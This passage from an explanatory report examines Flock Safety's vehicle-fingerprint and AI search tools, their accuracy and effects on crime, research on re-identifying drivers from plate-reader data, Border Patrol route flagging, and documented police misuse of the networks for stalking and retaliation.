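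Police can search well beyond the cameras they own. In remarks quoted by the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, Langley said that housing estates, hotels and shopping centres may pay for a camera, but usually only the police look at its pictures. Police forces can also share their records with one another. Lieberman (2026) writes in *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR*, an article for Flock, that thousands of agencies do this.

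### What the Vehicle Fingerprint records

Flock calls its set of traits a Vehicle Fingerprint, or more recently a Vehicle Signature. In another brochure, the company lists the search filters as make, body type, colour, state of registration, decals, bumper stickers, back racks and top racks. Lieberman adds toolboxes, temporary plates and missing plates. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* also mentions damage and aftermarket wheels.

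None of Flock's lists includes the vehicle's model, though Gioino reports that the cameras log it. A make and body type can cover several models, so a filter for grey Volkswagen hatchbacks would return both Golfs and Polos.

Langley described the technology more modestly to a television station, saying that the camera takes a static picture of a car and "then we read the license plate". His description leaves out most of the features advertised in the brochures. In a 2024 presentation quoted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026), the company recommends the fingerprint to police for when they don't have the full plate. It also offers a search for vehicles that travel together.

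Officers can combine a partial plate number with a description of the vehicle. If a witness remembers three characters of a plate and a dark pick-up with a toolbox, the characters may match hundreds of vehicles, but officers can rule out most of them by colour and the toolbox.

### Searching with a photograph or a sentence

Flock sells a package called Advanced Search that lets police upload a picture of a vehicle from another source, such as a doorbell camera, a cash machine or a witness's phone, and look for that vehicle in the network's records. This comes close to re-identification as researchers define it, with the uploaded picture as the query and the network's pictures as the gallery. When Government Technology described the package, it cost between $2,500 and $5,000 a year, depending on how many Flock cameras the police force ran.

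Since February 2025, officers have also been able to search by typing a description in ordinary language. Flock calls this tool FreeForm. At its launch, Flock Safety (2025) gave the example "blue SUV with a racing stripe". The product page, Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm*, includes "dark SUV with rear bumper damage". Officers can run these searches on other organisations' cameras where sharing is enabled, and can ask for an alert when a new match appears.

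Police have also used the same tool to search for people at least hundreds of times, with queries such as "person on skateboard", according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Wired reporters reconstructed part of the search screen from code that Flock sends to officers' browsers and found that the tool blocks some terms for race, ethnicity and religion, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*.

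Accounts differ on which cameras FreeForm covers. TechRadar reports that free-text queries work with full video cameras but not plate readers. Flock's product page says that searches for people return results only from video, while searches for vehicles return results from both video and plate readers. The simplest explanation is that TechRadar's limit applies only to searches for people.

### Labels or feature vectors

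Flock doesn't explain in its public descriptions how the software matches pictures. It could compare attribute labels, such as "grey", "hatchback" and "roof rack", or learned feature vectors.

Suppose two grey hatchbacks of the same model have no stickers or racks. If the system stores only labels, their records are identical apart from the plate, and a search returns both. If it stores feature vectors, it can rank one above the other because of a dent that no label describes. It could also link a car's sightings automatically, before anyone describes or asks about the car. A system that uses only labels can't do that reliably, so "fingerprint" would be a misleading name for it.

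The search filters look like labels, and some of the training work appears to involve labelling. Using material that Flock had exposed by accident, 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* found that the company hired workers in the Philippines to review and classify footage. Engineers need such classifications to train software that recognises traits.

Free-text search is harder to explain with a fixed list of labels, because none of the published lists includes racing stripes. Flock may convert the officer's sentence and the pictures into vectors and compare them, as CLIP does. Or a vision-language model may describe each picture in advance, and the search then looks for the officer's words in those descriptions. Photo upload could also compare vectors, or it could extract labels from the uploaded picture and use them as filters.

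Flock Group's patent *System and method for object based query of video content* (2020), by Langley and a co-founder, supports both readings. Its abstract describes a database that stores each object's class and traits with a confidence score, a time and a place. A machine-written summary on a patent website adds that the method calculates "fingerprint data" for each object and compares it across video streams. That sounds like a feature vector, but companies patent many things they never use.

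Flock publishes accuracy figures only for plates. Lieberman reports that the cameras capture over 99% of vehicles in clear or rainy weather and over 98% at dawn and dusk, and that they read plates with over 96% accuracy. She gives no figures for night-time or for colour, make, racks or stickers.

It's also unclear whether the 96% refers to whole plates or single characters. If it refers to characters, and errors are independent, the software would read a seven-character plate correctly only 0.96⁷ ≈ 75% of the time. If it refers to plates, a 4% error rate would still mean 800 million misread plates in 20 billion vehicle reads, roughly the number Flock processes in a month. The search screen displays a warning that AI can make mistakes, but TechRadar notes that officers have no real way to judge how often it does.

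### How a few traits narrow a search

Attribute search can work without a plate. Suppose that 500,000 vehicles passed a city's cameras in a week, and that a witness saw a grey hatchback of a particular make and model with a roof rack and a sticker. Calculating how many vehicles match this description is simple if the traits are assumed to be independent, so that a roof rack, for example, is equally common on every kind of car.

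| Filter | Share of vehicles that fit | Vehicles left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 500,000 |
| Make, model and colour | 1 in 2,000 | 250 |
| Roof rack | 1 in 10 | 25 |
| Sticker | 1 in 25 | 1 |

On average, about one car in the records will fit three unremarkable details by chance, so these details identify a car less reliably than a plate number does. If the wanted car is in the records, the chance that it is the only match is only about 37%. If it never passed a camera, the chance that at least one wrong car fits is about 63%, and an officer who finds exactly one result may easily take it for the right one.

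Real traits are rarely independent. If the model is popular with cyclists and a quarter of its owners fit a roof rack, about 62 cars pass the second filter and two or three pass the third. A sticker handed out by a local school may also be much more common in one district than across the city.

Each filter can also remove the right car. If the software records each of the three details correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the car's sightings will pass all three filters. The search may still find the car if it passed several cameras, but not if the sticker is on the rear window and every camera photographs only the fronts of cars. An officer can drop the sticker from the search, but then has 25 cars to check.

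In a testimonial on Flock's product page, an operator at the Elk Grove police department says that finding a car used to mean going through as many as 6,000 hits, and that FreeForm now returns three. The testimonial includes no figure for how often the wanted car is missing from those three.

### Other suppliers

Neology, a rival plate-reader company in San Diego, has patented a similar idea. *Automatic license plate recognition (ALPR) and vehicle identification profile methods and systems* (Crary, Istenes and colleagues, 2022) describes software that sorts a vehicle's reads to build an identification profile, then uses details from an image to identify the vehicle. "Profile" is as vague as "fingerprint", and the patent's abstract doesn't show what Neology's customers can search.

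Axon, best known for Tasers and police body cameras, began shipping Fleet 3 in 2021, a video system for patrol cars that includes a plate reader. A reader in a patrol car can scan parked cars on streets without fixed cameras, but it records a place only when an officer drives by. The ACLU cites an Axon help page on looking up records in Flock.

The chip maker NVIDIA has patented a way to train a neural network to match vehicles by appearance across multiple cameras (Kumar, Aghdasi and colleagues, 2022, *Training neural networks for vehicle re-identification*). Two of the inventors, Kumar and Weill, also worked on the small triplet-loss network whose accuracy fell as the VERI-Wild gallery grew. The patent is not evidence that any police force uses the method.

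The clearest example outside the United States is Shenzhen, where SenseTime supplied Yu and colleagues with records that certainly contained feature vectors. The records were for traffic research, so they don't show that Shenzhen's police search by these vectors. But the project shows that a company can compute them for a whole city's traffic, so cost is an unlikely reason for a US supplier to keep using labels.

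### The size of the networks

Flock had more than 100,000 cameras in the United States in November 2026, according to *What We Know* (Seets, 2026), a summary for the Pew Research Center. *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (DeFlock The USA, 2026) reports 123,638 in service, based on a researcher's dataset from September, and rejects a higher figure that included devices Flock never built. DeFlock The USA campaigns against the cameras, so its preference for the lower number makes that number more believable. Jalopnik's figure of 80,000 is out of date by either count.

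By late August 2026, people had mapped 137,000 plate readers made by Flock and other companies, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Subtracting Flock's cameras from that number wouldn't give a reliable count of its rivals' cameras, because the Flock count comes from a different source and the map may miss many cameras.

Lieberman says Flock records over 20 billion vehicle reads a month. Spread over 123,638 cameras, that is about 5,400 reads per camera per day. The rate is similar in Oakland, where SlashGear reports that 293 plate readers made over 638 million reads in 2025, or about 6,000 each per day.

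Hardly any of Oakland's license plate reads pointed to a crime, and most of those that did were alerts for stolen plates. Almost all of the stored records show cars that nobody was looking for. The cameras are more useful to detectives than this suggests, because detectives may later need a sighting that triggered no alert, as in the Brown University case.

### What the companies claim

Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?* claims that police use the company's products to solve 700,000 crimes a year, or 10% of reported crime in the United States. The figures come from a study that combined FBI data with a spring 2023 survey of Flock's own customers. A survey can count the cases in which officers used the cameras, but it can't show how many of those cases would have gone unsolved without them.

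Police1's *Study validates impact of Flock Safety’s LPR technology on crime clearance rates* describes a study that Flock worked on with researchers from two Texas universities. In the study, one more camera per sworn officer was associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate, the share of crimes that police count as solved. For a force of 200 officers, that would mean 200 more cameras. Police forces that buy many cameras may also differ in other ways, such as having more money for detectives.

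In *The Future of Investigations*, Flock Safety credits its network with helping Tulsa, Oklahoma, and Cobb County, Georgia, solve every homicide. We can't tell what the cameras contributed without knowing the earlier rates and what else the police changed. Flock Safety also reports that its license plate readers helped police in Colorado recover six abducted children in five months. Finding even one child sooner is a serious benefit, but six cases are too few to show how often the cameras make the difference.

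Boulder, also in Colorado, reports on its *Flock Safety* web page that vehicle thefts have fallen 34.5% since it adopted the cameras. Vehicle theft has been falling across the country, so some of Boulder's decline would probably have happened anyway. A fair test has to compare places that installed cameras with similar places that didn't.

### What independent studies found

In a 2026 working paper, Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, criminologists and former police officers, compared crime figures from 216 police agencies that had activated fixed Flock readers at different times with those from about 1,800 other agencies of similar size. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not fund the work, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

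Mourtgos and Adams report in City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, that vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison agencies in the year after the cameras went live. Other property crime didn't fall by a similar amount, so a general drop in crime or a change in reporting is a less likely explanation.

The cameras may not have caused the whole fall, though. It was largest in the places that had the most vehicle theft beforehand. Perhaps cameras help most there, but thefts also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, which is when a city is most likely to buy cameras. Mourtgos and Adams also note that police often buy them as part of a wider effort against car theft.

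Arrests for vehicle theft rose by about 16%, but the rise began a few months before the recorded activation dates, so the cameras can't explain all of it. Police cleared 8.2% of reported vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 16% increase would raise that to only about 9.5%.

In Flock's own survey, more than 40% of agencies reported that Flock was involved in recovering at least half of the stolen vehicles in their area. Mourtgos and Adams found no detectable change in how many stolen vehicles police recovered overall, although a typical recovery came about six hours sooner. Both results could be true, since a camera can be involved in a recovery that would have happened anyway. Owners find many stolen cars themselves, and others turn up abandoned or crashed.

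Mourtgos and Adams also note that a recovery through a camera requires a plate-reading alert, which occurs only if the plate is readable and someone has put it on a hotlist. The study compares agencies before and after they installed the whole system, so it does not separately estimate the effect of searches by colour, sticker or free text. Evidence for those searches still consists of individual cases and testimonials.

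Earlier research found mixed results. *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations* (Koper and Lum, 2019) studied a city that had installed nearly 100 fixed readers. Police there solved more car thefts and robberies afterwards, especially where the readers were concentrated, but the improvement was not statistically significant when other factors were taken into account. Two older randomised experiments tested readers on patrol cars. One found no detectable effect on car theft, and the other found more arrests and recoveries but no fall in theft.

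Another city put readers at every entrance and exit. *An evaluation of a major expansion* found that shootings, vehicle thefts and property crime fell, but violent crime as a whole did not. The study compared crime before and after the expansion, so other events in the city around the same time could have affected the result.

Studies may disagree partly because police use the equipment differently. National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* lists as factors the number and position of the readers, how often the police update their hotlists, and whether officers may pursue a car after an alert. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, reviewed many tests of plate readers and concluded that their effects depend heavily on the organisation using them. In the city with readers at every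 entrance, for instance, certain investigative units seem to have used them more than patrol officers, who are usually the ones able to stop a stolen car.

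## What linked sightings reveal about people

A stored sighting records a vehicle, place and time, but not who was driving or why. Someone with enough sightings of one car can often work out both from the places it keeps returning to. Nearly all the published evidence on this comes from plate-reader data, which links a car's sightings by plate number. Appearance matching allows the same inferences about cars whose plates cameras couldn't read, though with more mistakes.

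### Finding a home and a workplace

Suppose a plate reader on a patrol car records the grey hatchback 40 times in a year. In 22 of the records, all from the middle of the night, the car is on one block of Elm Street. In 11 others, all from weekday mornings, it is outside an office building. The driver probably lives on or near that block and works in or near that building.

A fixed camera records only passing cars, so its evidence is less direct. If the hatchback drives north past a camera at 6.40 pm, and no camera records it again until it comes back south at 7.50 am, it probably spent the night somewhere to the north. If the pattern repeats for a few weeks, the driver very likely lives in the streets beyond the camera, but those streets may contain anywhere from 20 to 2,000 homes.

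Ars Technica's *We Know Where You've Been* tested such guesses on real records in 2015. The news site had obtained the Oakland police's entire plate-reader dataset, which it puts at over 4.6 million reads of 1.1 million plates. Police had collected the reads with 33 readers between December 2010 and May 2014. City council member Dan Kalb gave reporter Cyrus Farivar only a plate number, and within a minute Farivar had found the block where Kalb lived. Police readers had scanned the car there about 30 times, according to The World's *License plate reader* (2016).

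The journalists also looked up a car parked at an Oakland bar. The police had read its plate 48 times over two years, in one cluster near the bar and a much larger one 24 blocks north. Ars Technica concluded that anyone with enough data can "often—but not always" guess where a person lives or works, most easily if that person has regular habits.

Kalb was an easy case because the readers had passed that block so often. The dataset has only about four reads per plate over more than three years. An extract in Hot Air's *Where someone goes can reveal a great deal* (2015) confirms that most vehicles had only a few reads, although the police had recorded one car 459 times on a single block. The records therefore revealed a lot about some drivers but very little about most.

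Networks have since become much denser. Oakland's 638 million reads in 2025 are almost 140 times as many as that whole dataset contained. If those reads covered the same number of plates, each plate would average about 580 reads that year. *City-scale holographic traffic flow data based on vehicular trajectory resampling* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses records from Xuancheng, a Chinese city with plate readers at 97% of its intersections. The readers produced 4 million records a day from 80,000 vehicles, or about 50 per vehicle. The researchers rebuilt continuous journeys from these records, but restricted access to the raw journeys because of the risk to personal information.

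### From places to a name and private facts

Anyone with one legible plate and access to a vehicle register can get the owner's name. Without a plate, knowing where someone lives and works may be enough, because few people share both locations. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes an analysis of US census data in which about 20 people, on average, shared a home or work location, and the pair of locations singled out 5% of people. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* cites up to 35% for phone users, based on the two masts that each phone contacted most. The proportion of people who can be identified depends on how precisely someone knows the two places, and on having a list of who lives and works where.

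Either route can lead to the wrong person. A register names the owner, but a partner or teenage child may have been driving. A nurse on night shifts leaves the car at work overnight, so the usual rule gives the hospital as the nurse's home. The register entry for a hire car names only the rental company, though police can ask the company who rented it, as they did in the Brown University case.

Regular stops can suggest things the driver never chose to disclose. The law professor Catherine Crump, quoted by the law-school research centre Stanford CIS, says of the Oakland data that people who regularly park outside a mosque at times of worship are probably Muslim, and that a car often found at a particular beer bar may belong to an enthusiast or to someone with a drinking problem. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Location Privacy Threats and Protections in 6G Vehicular Networks*, say that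 location data can also suggest political views, and that a burglar could use it to learn when a driver is away. Their survey mainly concerns data that cars transmit themselves, but a camera record of the same trips would support the same conclusions.

These guesses are less reliable than the ones about home and work. The car outside the mosque might belong to a caterer, and the one outside a union office might belong to someone visiting the dentist next door. A fixed camera near a clinic shows only that a car passed, unless another camera 200 metres further on records it 50 minutes later, which suggests it stopped. Linking errors can also lead to false guesses. Even with pictures of plates, the system Yu and colleagues tested in Shenzhen mixed some vehicles' records with others', which could place a driver at a clinic they never visited.

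### How few sightings single out one vehicle

Researchers measure the risk in a set of location records by checking how many people or vehicles fit a few known points. Suppose that an outsider knows a set Q of sightings of vehicle i. Then

Kᵢ = the number of vehicles whose records include every sighting in Q

Kᵢ is at least 1, because the vehicle itself always fits. If Kᵢ is exactly 1, the outsider has found the vehicle's record and can look up all its other sightings.

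The best-known result comes from mobile phone records. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) analysed records of the nearest mast and the hour for 1.5 million people, and four of these points singled out 95% of them. Making the records coarser helped surprisingly little, because the share of people who were unique fell only as about the 1/10 power of the resolution. Records ten times as coarse would still single out about 79% as many people (10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79).

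Gao, Sun and Cai (2019), in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*, made the same measurement on plate-reader data. In March 2017, 516 fixed readers in Guangzhou, China, produced 260 million records of 14 million vehicles. Comparing all the vehicles would have taken too long, so the researchers picked 100,000 at random. They drew a few records from each vehicle's month and counted how many vehicles in the sample shared those records. Five records singled out about 90% of the sampled vehicles, even with exact times replaced by half-day periods.

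That figure applies to the sample, which is 1/140 of the full dataset. About one vehicle in ten shared its five records with at least one other vehicle in the sample, so the average vehicle would have at least 0.1 × 140 = 14 matches among all 14 million. Most of these matches may belong to cars on a few busy commuter routes, which would leave many other vehicles unique. But the share of unique vehicles in the whole city must be below 90%, and Gao and colleagues didn't measure how far below. Real systems, however, store times to the second, which the researchers say is enough to single out most vehicles.

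Researchers have argued for years about this effect of sample size. In *Experiments and Analyses of Anonymization Mechanisms for Trajectory Data Publishing*, Sun, Ma and colleagues describe a debate in the journal *Science* in which two groups reached opposite conclusions about how easily people can be re-identified. One critic estimated that only 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of about 20 million.

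Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the critic's method on three months of phone records. From a sample of 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. Using a statistical model, they estimate that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. Under milder assumptions, the minimum they could prove was 22% with four points and 87% with five. The critic's figure was much too low, at least for phone data.

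### Fixed cameras compared with phones

A phone can leave a record anywhere with a signal, while a fixed camera records only the cars on its road. A driver who avoids main roads may leave few recorded locations or none. Having fewer records also protects phone users. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four locations singled out nearly 75% of the phone users it studied in Shenzhen, and linked the city's lower overall re-identification risk to people making fewer calls.

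A car that passes one motorway camera usually passes the next one too, as do the cars around it, so the second sighting does little to distinguish it. Gao and colleagues found that consecutive records singled out far fewer vehicles than scattered ones. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Re-identification of Vehicular Location-Based Metadata*, found the same effect in taxi GPS records. Four points spread through the day, each accurate to 20 minutes and a two-kilometre square, singled out 95.35% of taxis in Shenzhen and 96.75% in Shanghai, but points close together in time singled out fewer. Taxis roam more than commuters' cars, so these percentages are probably too high for ordinary drivers.

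In other ways, cameras expose people more than phones do. Each sighting has an exact position, and Gao and colleagues note that a publisher can't blur it without ruining the data for traffic research. Outsiders can also collect known points much more easily, because anyone on the pavement can see a neighbour's car pass a camera and note the time, while hardly anyone can tell which mast the neighbour's phone is using.

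### Replacing plates with random numbers

Before publishing plate-reader data, agencies often replace each plate with a random number. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, removed the plates when it released some of Oakland's data. It wrote that anyone can anonymise such data "easily with a few clicks", either by deleting the column of plates or by replacing its contents with random numbers. Deleting the column breaks the link between a car's sightings, but a random number that stays the same all day keeps that day's sightings linked.

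The invented table below shows one day of published records for four cars.

| Random number | 8–9 am | 12–1 pm | 5–6 pm | 8–9 pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | Mill Road | Clinic Lane | Station Bridge | Chapel Street |
| 2096 | Mill Road | Retail park | Harbour Road | – |
| 8813 | East Gate | Clinic Lane | Station Bridge | Mill Road |
| 5530 | Mill Road | – | East Gate | Retail park |

A colleague of the grey hatchback's driver remembers seeing the car on Mill Road just after 8 am and on Station Bridge at about 5.30 pm. Three cars match the morning sighting and two match the afternoon one, but only 4471 matches both. The colleague now knows that the hatchback was also on Clinic Lane at lunchtime and on Chapel Street in the evening. If the random numbers stay the same for a month, the colleague can trace the car's recorded sightings for the whole month.

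Two sightings would match many more cars in a real city, but a colleague or former partner may know of dozens of sightings. Gao and colleagues conclude that random numbers are "far from enough to protect privacy", and their results support this conclusion more than they support EFF's advice.

Photographs can supply the known sightings. According to *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data*, New York's published taxi records disguised the cabs' numbers so poorly that people recovered them. Paparazzi pictures often showed the number of a celebrity's cab, so the celebrity's trip could be traced. A better disguise would have made this harder, but a photograph with a time and a place would still have provided a known sighting.

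A second dataset can serve the same purpose. In *Quantifying privacy vulnerability under linkage attack across multi-source individual mobility data*, Gao, Lu and Cai (2020) successfully linked anonymised plate records to parking records for 71.63% of individuals under one common way of publishing the data and 36.55% under another.

An agency could also give each car a new random number at every camera, but travel times may be enough to reconnect the sightings. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Vehicle Trajectory Adversary Model Based on VLPR Data*, propose a way to link a vehicle's path in plate data that an agency has stripped of identifying details. Their method starts from the average speed on each road. If the records include pictures or feature vectors, software can also link them by appearance. Feature vectors are designed to show which sightings belong to the same car, although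 Yu and colleagues described receiving them instead of pictures as anonymisation.

### Vehicles that travel together

Police can also search a whole network for patterns without starting from a particular car. The ACLU analysis *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) lists several such tools from Flock Safety. Convoy Search finds vehicles that cameras often record together, and another search finds vehicles that have appeared at several chosen locations. Multi-State Insights alerts police when a suspect vehicle turns up in more than one state.

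Flock doesn't publish its method, but a simple convoy search would count how often two plates pass the same camera within a minute of each other. Suppose a city has 100,000 cars, and any given pair has a one-in-a-million chance of passing five cameras together in a month by coincidence. If police already suspect one car, they can expect about 0.1 coincidental matches for it, so a match is worth investigating. But the city has about 5 billion pairs of cars, and searching them all would return around 5,000 coincidental matches. Many of the other matches would also be innocent, such as neighbours who work the same shift or parents on the same school run.

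Stanley objects to this second kind of use, in which the network generates suspicions instead of helping police follow up existing ones. He also points out that nobody outside Flock knows the error rates, and that software trained on past criminal records could treat living in a heavily policed neighbourhood as suspicious. He has no evidence that Flock's software does this, but Flock has published nothing that would rule it out.

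S.T.O.P. (2026), a New York privacy group that campaigns against Flock, summarises an August 2026 WIRED report on a Flock platform that some police forces are testing. The platform uses AI to flag a driver's associates and track movement patterns, and combines these with police case files and commercial identity records to build profiles of people, including some who have not been charged with a crime. Officers can also draw an area on a map and search it for people who match a physical description. A wrong link between two cars could end up in one of these profiles, where an officer might not see how weak the original evidence was.

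### Routes flagged as suspicious

The US Border Patrol already uses travel patterns to choose which drivers to stop. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, draws on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of documents. The agency collects plate reads from its own cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, and from other agencies and private companies. For a time it had access to at least 1,600 Flock plate readers in 22 states.

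Former officials told the reporters that the software learns "patterns of life" from these reads and flags unusual ones for a person to review. Agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious. The reporters couldn't establish how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. Once agents pick a car, they may ask local police to stop it for a minor traffic offence, so the driver doesn't learn the real reason.

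Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, in 2022 and came back the next day. Federal agents knew that Schott had stayed in a hotel about 80 miles from the border and had met a female colleague there in the morning before a business meeting. At the agents' request, sheriff's deputies held Schott at the roadside for more than an hour and searched the car, but found nothing. The agents had most of the facts right but wrongly inferred smuggling from an ordinary work trip.

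It is unclear how often such flags are right. One former agent claimed the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official, from a different sector, knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean that most searches find nothing.

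A rough calculation shows why it would be hard for 85% of flags to be right. Suppose that 100,000 vehicles use a border road in a month and 100 of them carry contraband. If the software flags 80 of those and 2% of the rest, it flags about 2,000 innocent vehicles, and only about 4% of its flags are right. For 85% to be right, it could flag only 14 of the 99,900 innocent vehicles. Agents who review the flags may do better than the software alone, but the former agent's figure needs much stronger evidence than his recollection.

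The monitoring appears to be spreading. Fry and Johnson (2026) report in *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* that privacy advocates have mapped dozens of plate readers in California that the Border Patrol appears to operate. Cushing (2026) quotes a 404 Media investigation in *DHS Feeding Citizens' Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units*, which found that Border Patrol units also analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police.

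### Is driving on a public road private?

Defenders of these systems argue that a driver on a public road is in plain view, and that license plates exist to be read. A police officer may stand at a junction and write down the number of every passing car. A camera does the same job faster, so on this view it collects nothing private.

A collection of sightings can reveal facts that no single sighting contains. A passer-by who sees a car outside a mosque doesn't know where it was last night and soon forgets it, but a plate-reader network can show that the same car comes every Friday, which street it returns to and where it goes on Monday morning. In Farivar's search for Kalb's home, each of the 30 or so scans was of a car on a public street, and together they revealed where Kalb lived.

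Police could already learn much the same things by following a suspect's car. But following one car takes several officers, so police have to choose whom to follow, and they can't start until they have a reason. With stored records, they can trace any car's past movements at almost no cost. One could argue that a legitimate practice doesn't become wrong just because it becomes cheaper, but that depends on why it was acceptable in the first place. If it was acceptable because the expense kept police from following everyone, then removing that expense changes what drivers are exposed to, even though each observation is the same as before.

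The strength of this reply, however, depends on how often sightings are recorded. It is weak against four reads in three years and strong against 50 records a day, so it doesn't show that every roadside camera is wrong. In the extract published by Hot Air, Crump concludes that the law should restrict how long police keep the data, who may search it and in what circumstances.

Officers never look at most of the records, and it is hard to see how an unread record harms anyone. This is a fair defense of a system used only to look up particular cars, but a much weaker defense of software that examines every driver's movements for suspicious patterns, especially when police hide the reason for a stop and the driver cannot correct a wrong inference. After the Associated Press investigation, US senator Ed Markey wrote to the Border Patrol's parent agency that such practices "erode fundamental individual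 rights" without transparency and clear limits, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025).

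## Documented misuse and wrongful stops

Police officers have used plate-reader networks to follow former partners, and have stopped or jailed innocent drivers because of a misread plate or a similar-looking car. Most of the documented deliberate misuse involves searches by plate number, since an officer who wants to follow a spouse or an ex usually knows the plate already. A vehicle's appearance plays a larger role in the mistaken stops and jailings, at least two of which began with only a description of a vehicle.

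### Officers who followed their partners

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), which carries a Washington Post investigation, counts at least 50 officers whom authorities have accused of or charged with using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. In 26 of these cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, an ex's new partner or women they wanted to meet. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the 50 cases.

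Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend Marci Bakely and her teenage daughter about 600 times. The searches of Bakely's car went on for about 13 months, often between midnight and 4 am. Steffman texted her about where she had been, sometimes within minutes, and she asked a mechanic three times to check her car for a tracker. In July 2024 he told her he had used a Flock camera, but she believed he had done so only once. Months later she learned the real number from Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes police search logs released under public-records laws.

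Bakely asked for a restraining order in August 2025. A judge called Steffman's conduct "concerning" but denied the order because Bakely had no evidence that the stalking was continuing. She could not see his searches as he made them. State agents arrested Steffman that November on charges that included stalking and misuse of a plate reader. He died before the case came to trial.

A police lieutenant in Kansas pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking and received 18 months' probation. His former wife told police he had described the day-care centre whose location she was hiding from him. A California jury convicted a former deputy on 10 charges, including stalking, and he received six years in prison. Plate searches were only part of his conduct. In Idaho, the attorney general brought no charges against a sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car. The sheriff said he was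 checking the system's reliability, and misusing a plate reader is not in itself a crime in Idaho.

Victims have uncovered some of these cases themselves. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes a Milwaukee officer who allegedly looked up the license plates of a romantic partner and the partner's ex nearly 180 times in two months. The searches came to light only after the two checked their own plates on the website Have I Been Flocked. A detective who had investigated the officer was later charged with misusing the system too.

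In other places, the police found the misuse first. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit software flagged their searches. "The safeguards worked," the mayor said, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). But the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists two Savannah officers who had allegedly made about 400 searches each before the software flagged them, one for an ex-girlfriend and another acquaintance, and the other for a romantic rival.

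### Officers who followed their critics

The same database, compiled by a civil-liberties law firm, includes several cases of alleged retaliation. Deputies in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, searched for one man's car more than 100 times, allegedly because he had filed a complaint against a deputy. In Akron, Ohio, a police analyst and an officer tracked an activist who had criticised the police, and entered "activist recording" as the reason.

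In October 2026, Tyler Murkerson sued Flock, several users of its system, Coweta County in Georgia and the county's sheriff over searches whose purpose is much less clear. *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (Torpey, 2026) reports that deputies arrested Murkerson at a petrol station in 2023 and that a court later dismissed every charge. He sued the sheriff and two deputies in September 2024. The new complaint alleges that, while that case was pending, sheriff's office employees searched for his Toyota five times between May and November 2025, each time across more than 6,000 agencies' camera networks.

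WSB-TV's *Man says sheriff's office used Flock against him in retaliation for lawsuit* (2026) reports that Murkerson found the searches by typing his plate number into Have I Been Flocked. Two of the searches have logged reasons, "info" and "37". His lawyers argue that neither refers to an investigation, which Georgia law requires, and that the searches were punishment for his first lawsuit.

No court has ruled on these claims. The log is better evidence that two searches lacked a recorded purpose than that anyone was retaliating. It shows only five searches in 197 days, compared with hundreds in the stalking cases. The complaint also alleges that the employee who typed "37" did so for most of his thousands of searches, which suggests a careless habit and gives little indication of why he looked up this car. Murkerson says that deputies also parked near his home and business, but the search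 log wouldn't show that.

Three employees of the same sheriff's office resigned in August 2026 after an internal audit flagged their use of Flock, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *3 Coweta sheriff's employees resign amid Flock review*. The office asked state investigators to look into it. The resignations make misuse there more plausible, but they don't explain the searches for Murkerson's car.

### Immigration, abortion and protest searches

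Many police forces publish a list of prohibited uses for their cameras. Flock Safety's *Temple GA PD*, a public page about a Georgia department with four cameras, lists immigration enforcement and personal use as prohibited. It also lists the organisations that can search the department's data, including police in several other states, the US Postal Inspection Service and an Air Force base in Ohio. Temple can discipline its own officers for breaking the rules, but it has far less control over officers in other states who search its data.

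Dayton, Ohio, had a similar policy, but more than 140 agencies searched its cameras for immigration-related reasons over several years, according to the Institute for Justice database. In nearby Kettering, the police chief had promised that the cameras would not be used for immigration enforcement, but the system recorded 184 immigration-related searches in January 2026 alone. According to the same database, out-of-state agencies ran over 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's records. Only some of these concerned immigration, so the total is a poor measure of the scale of the problem.

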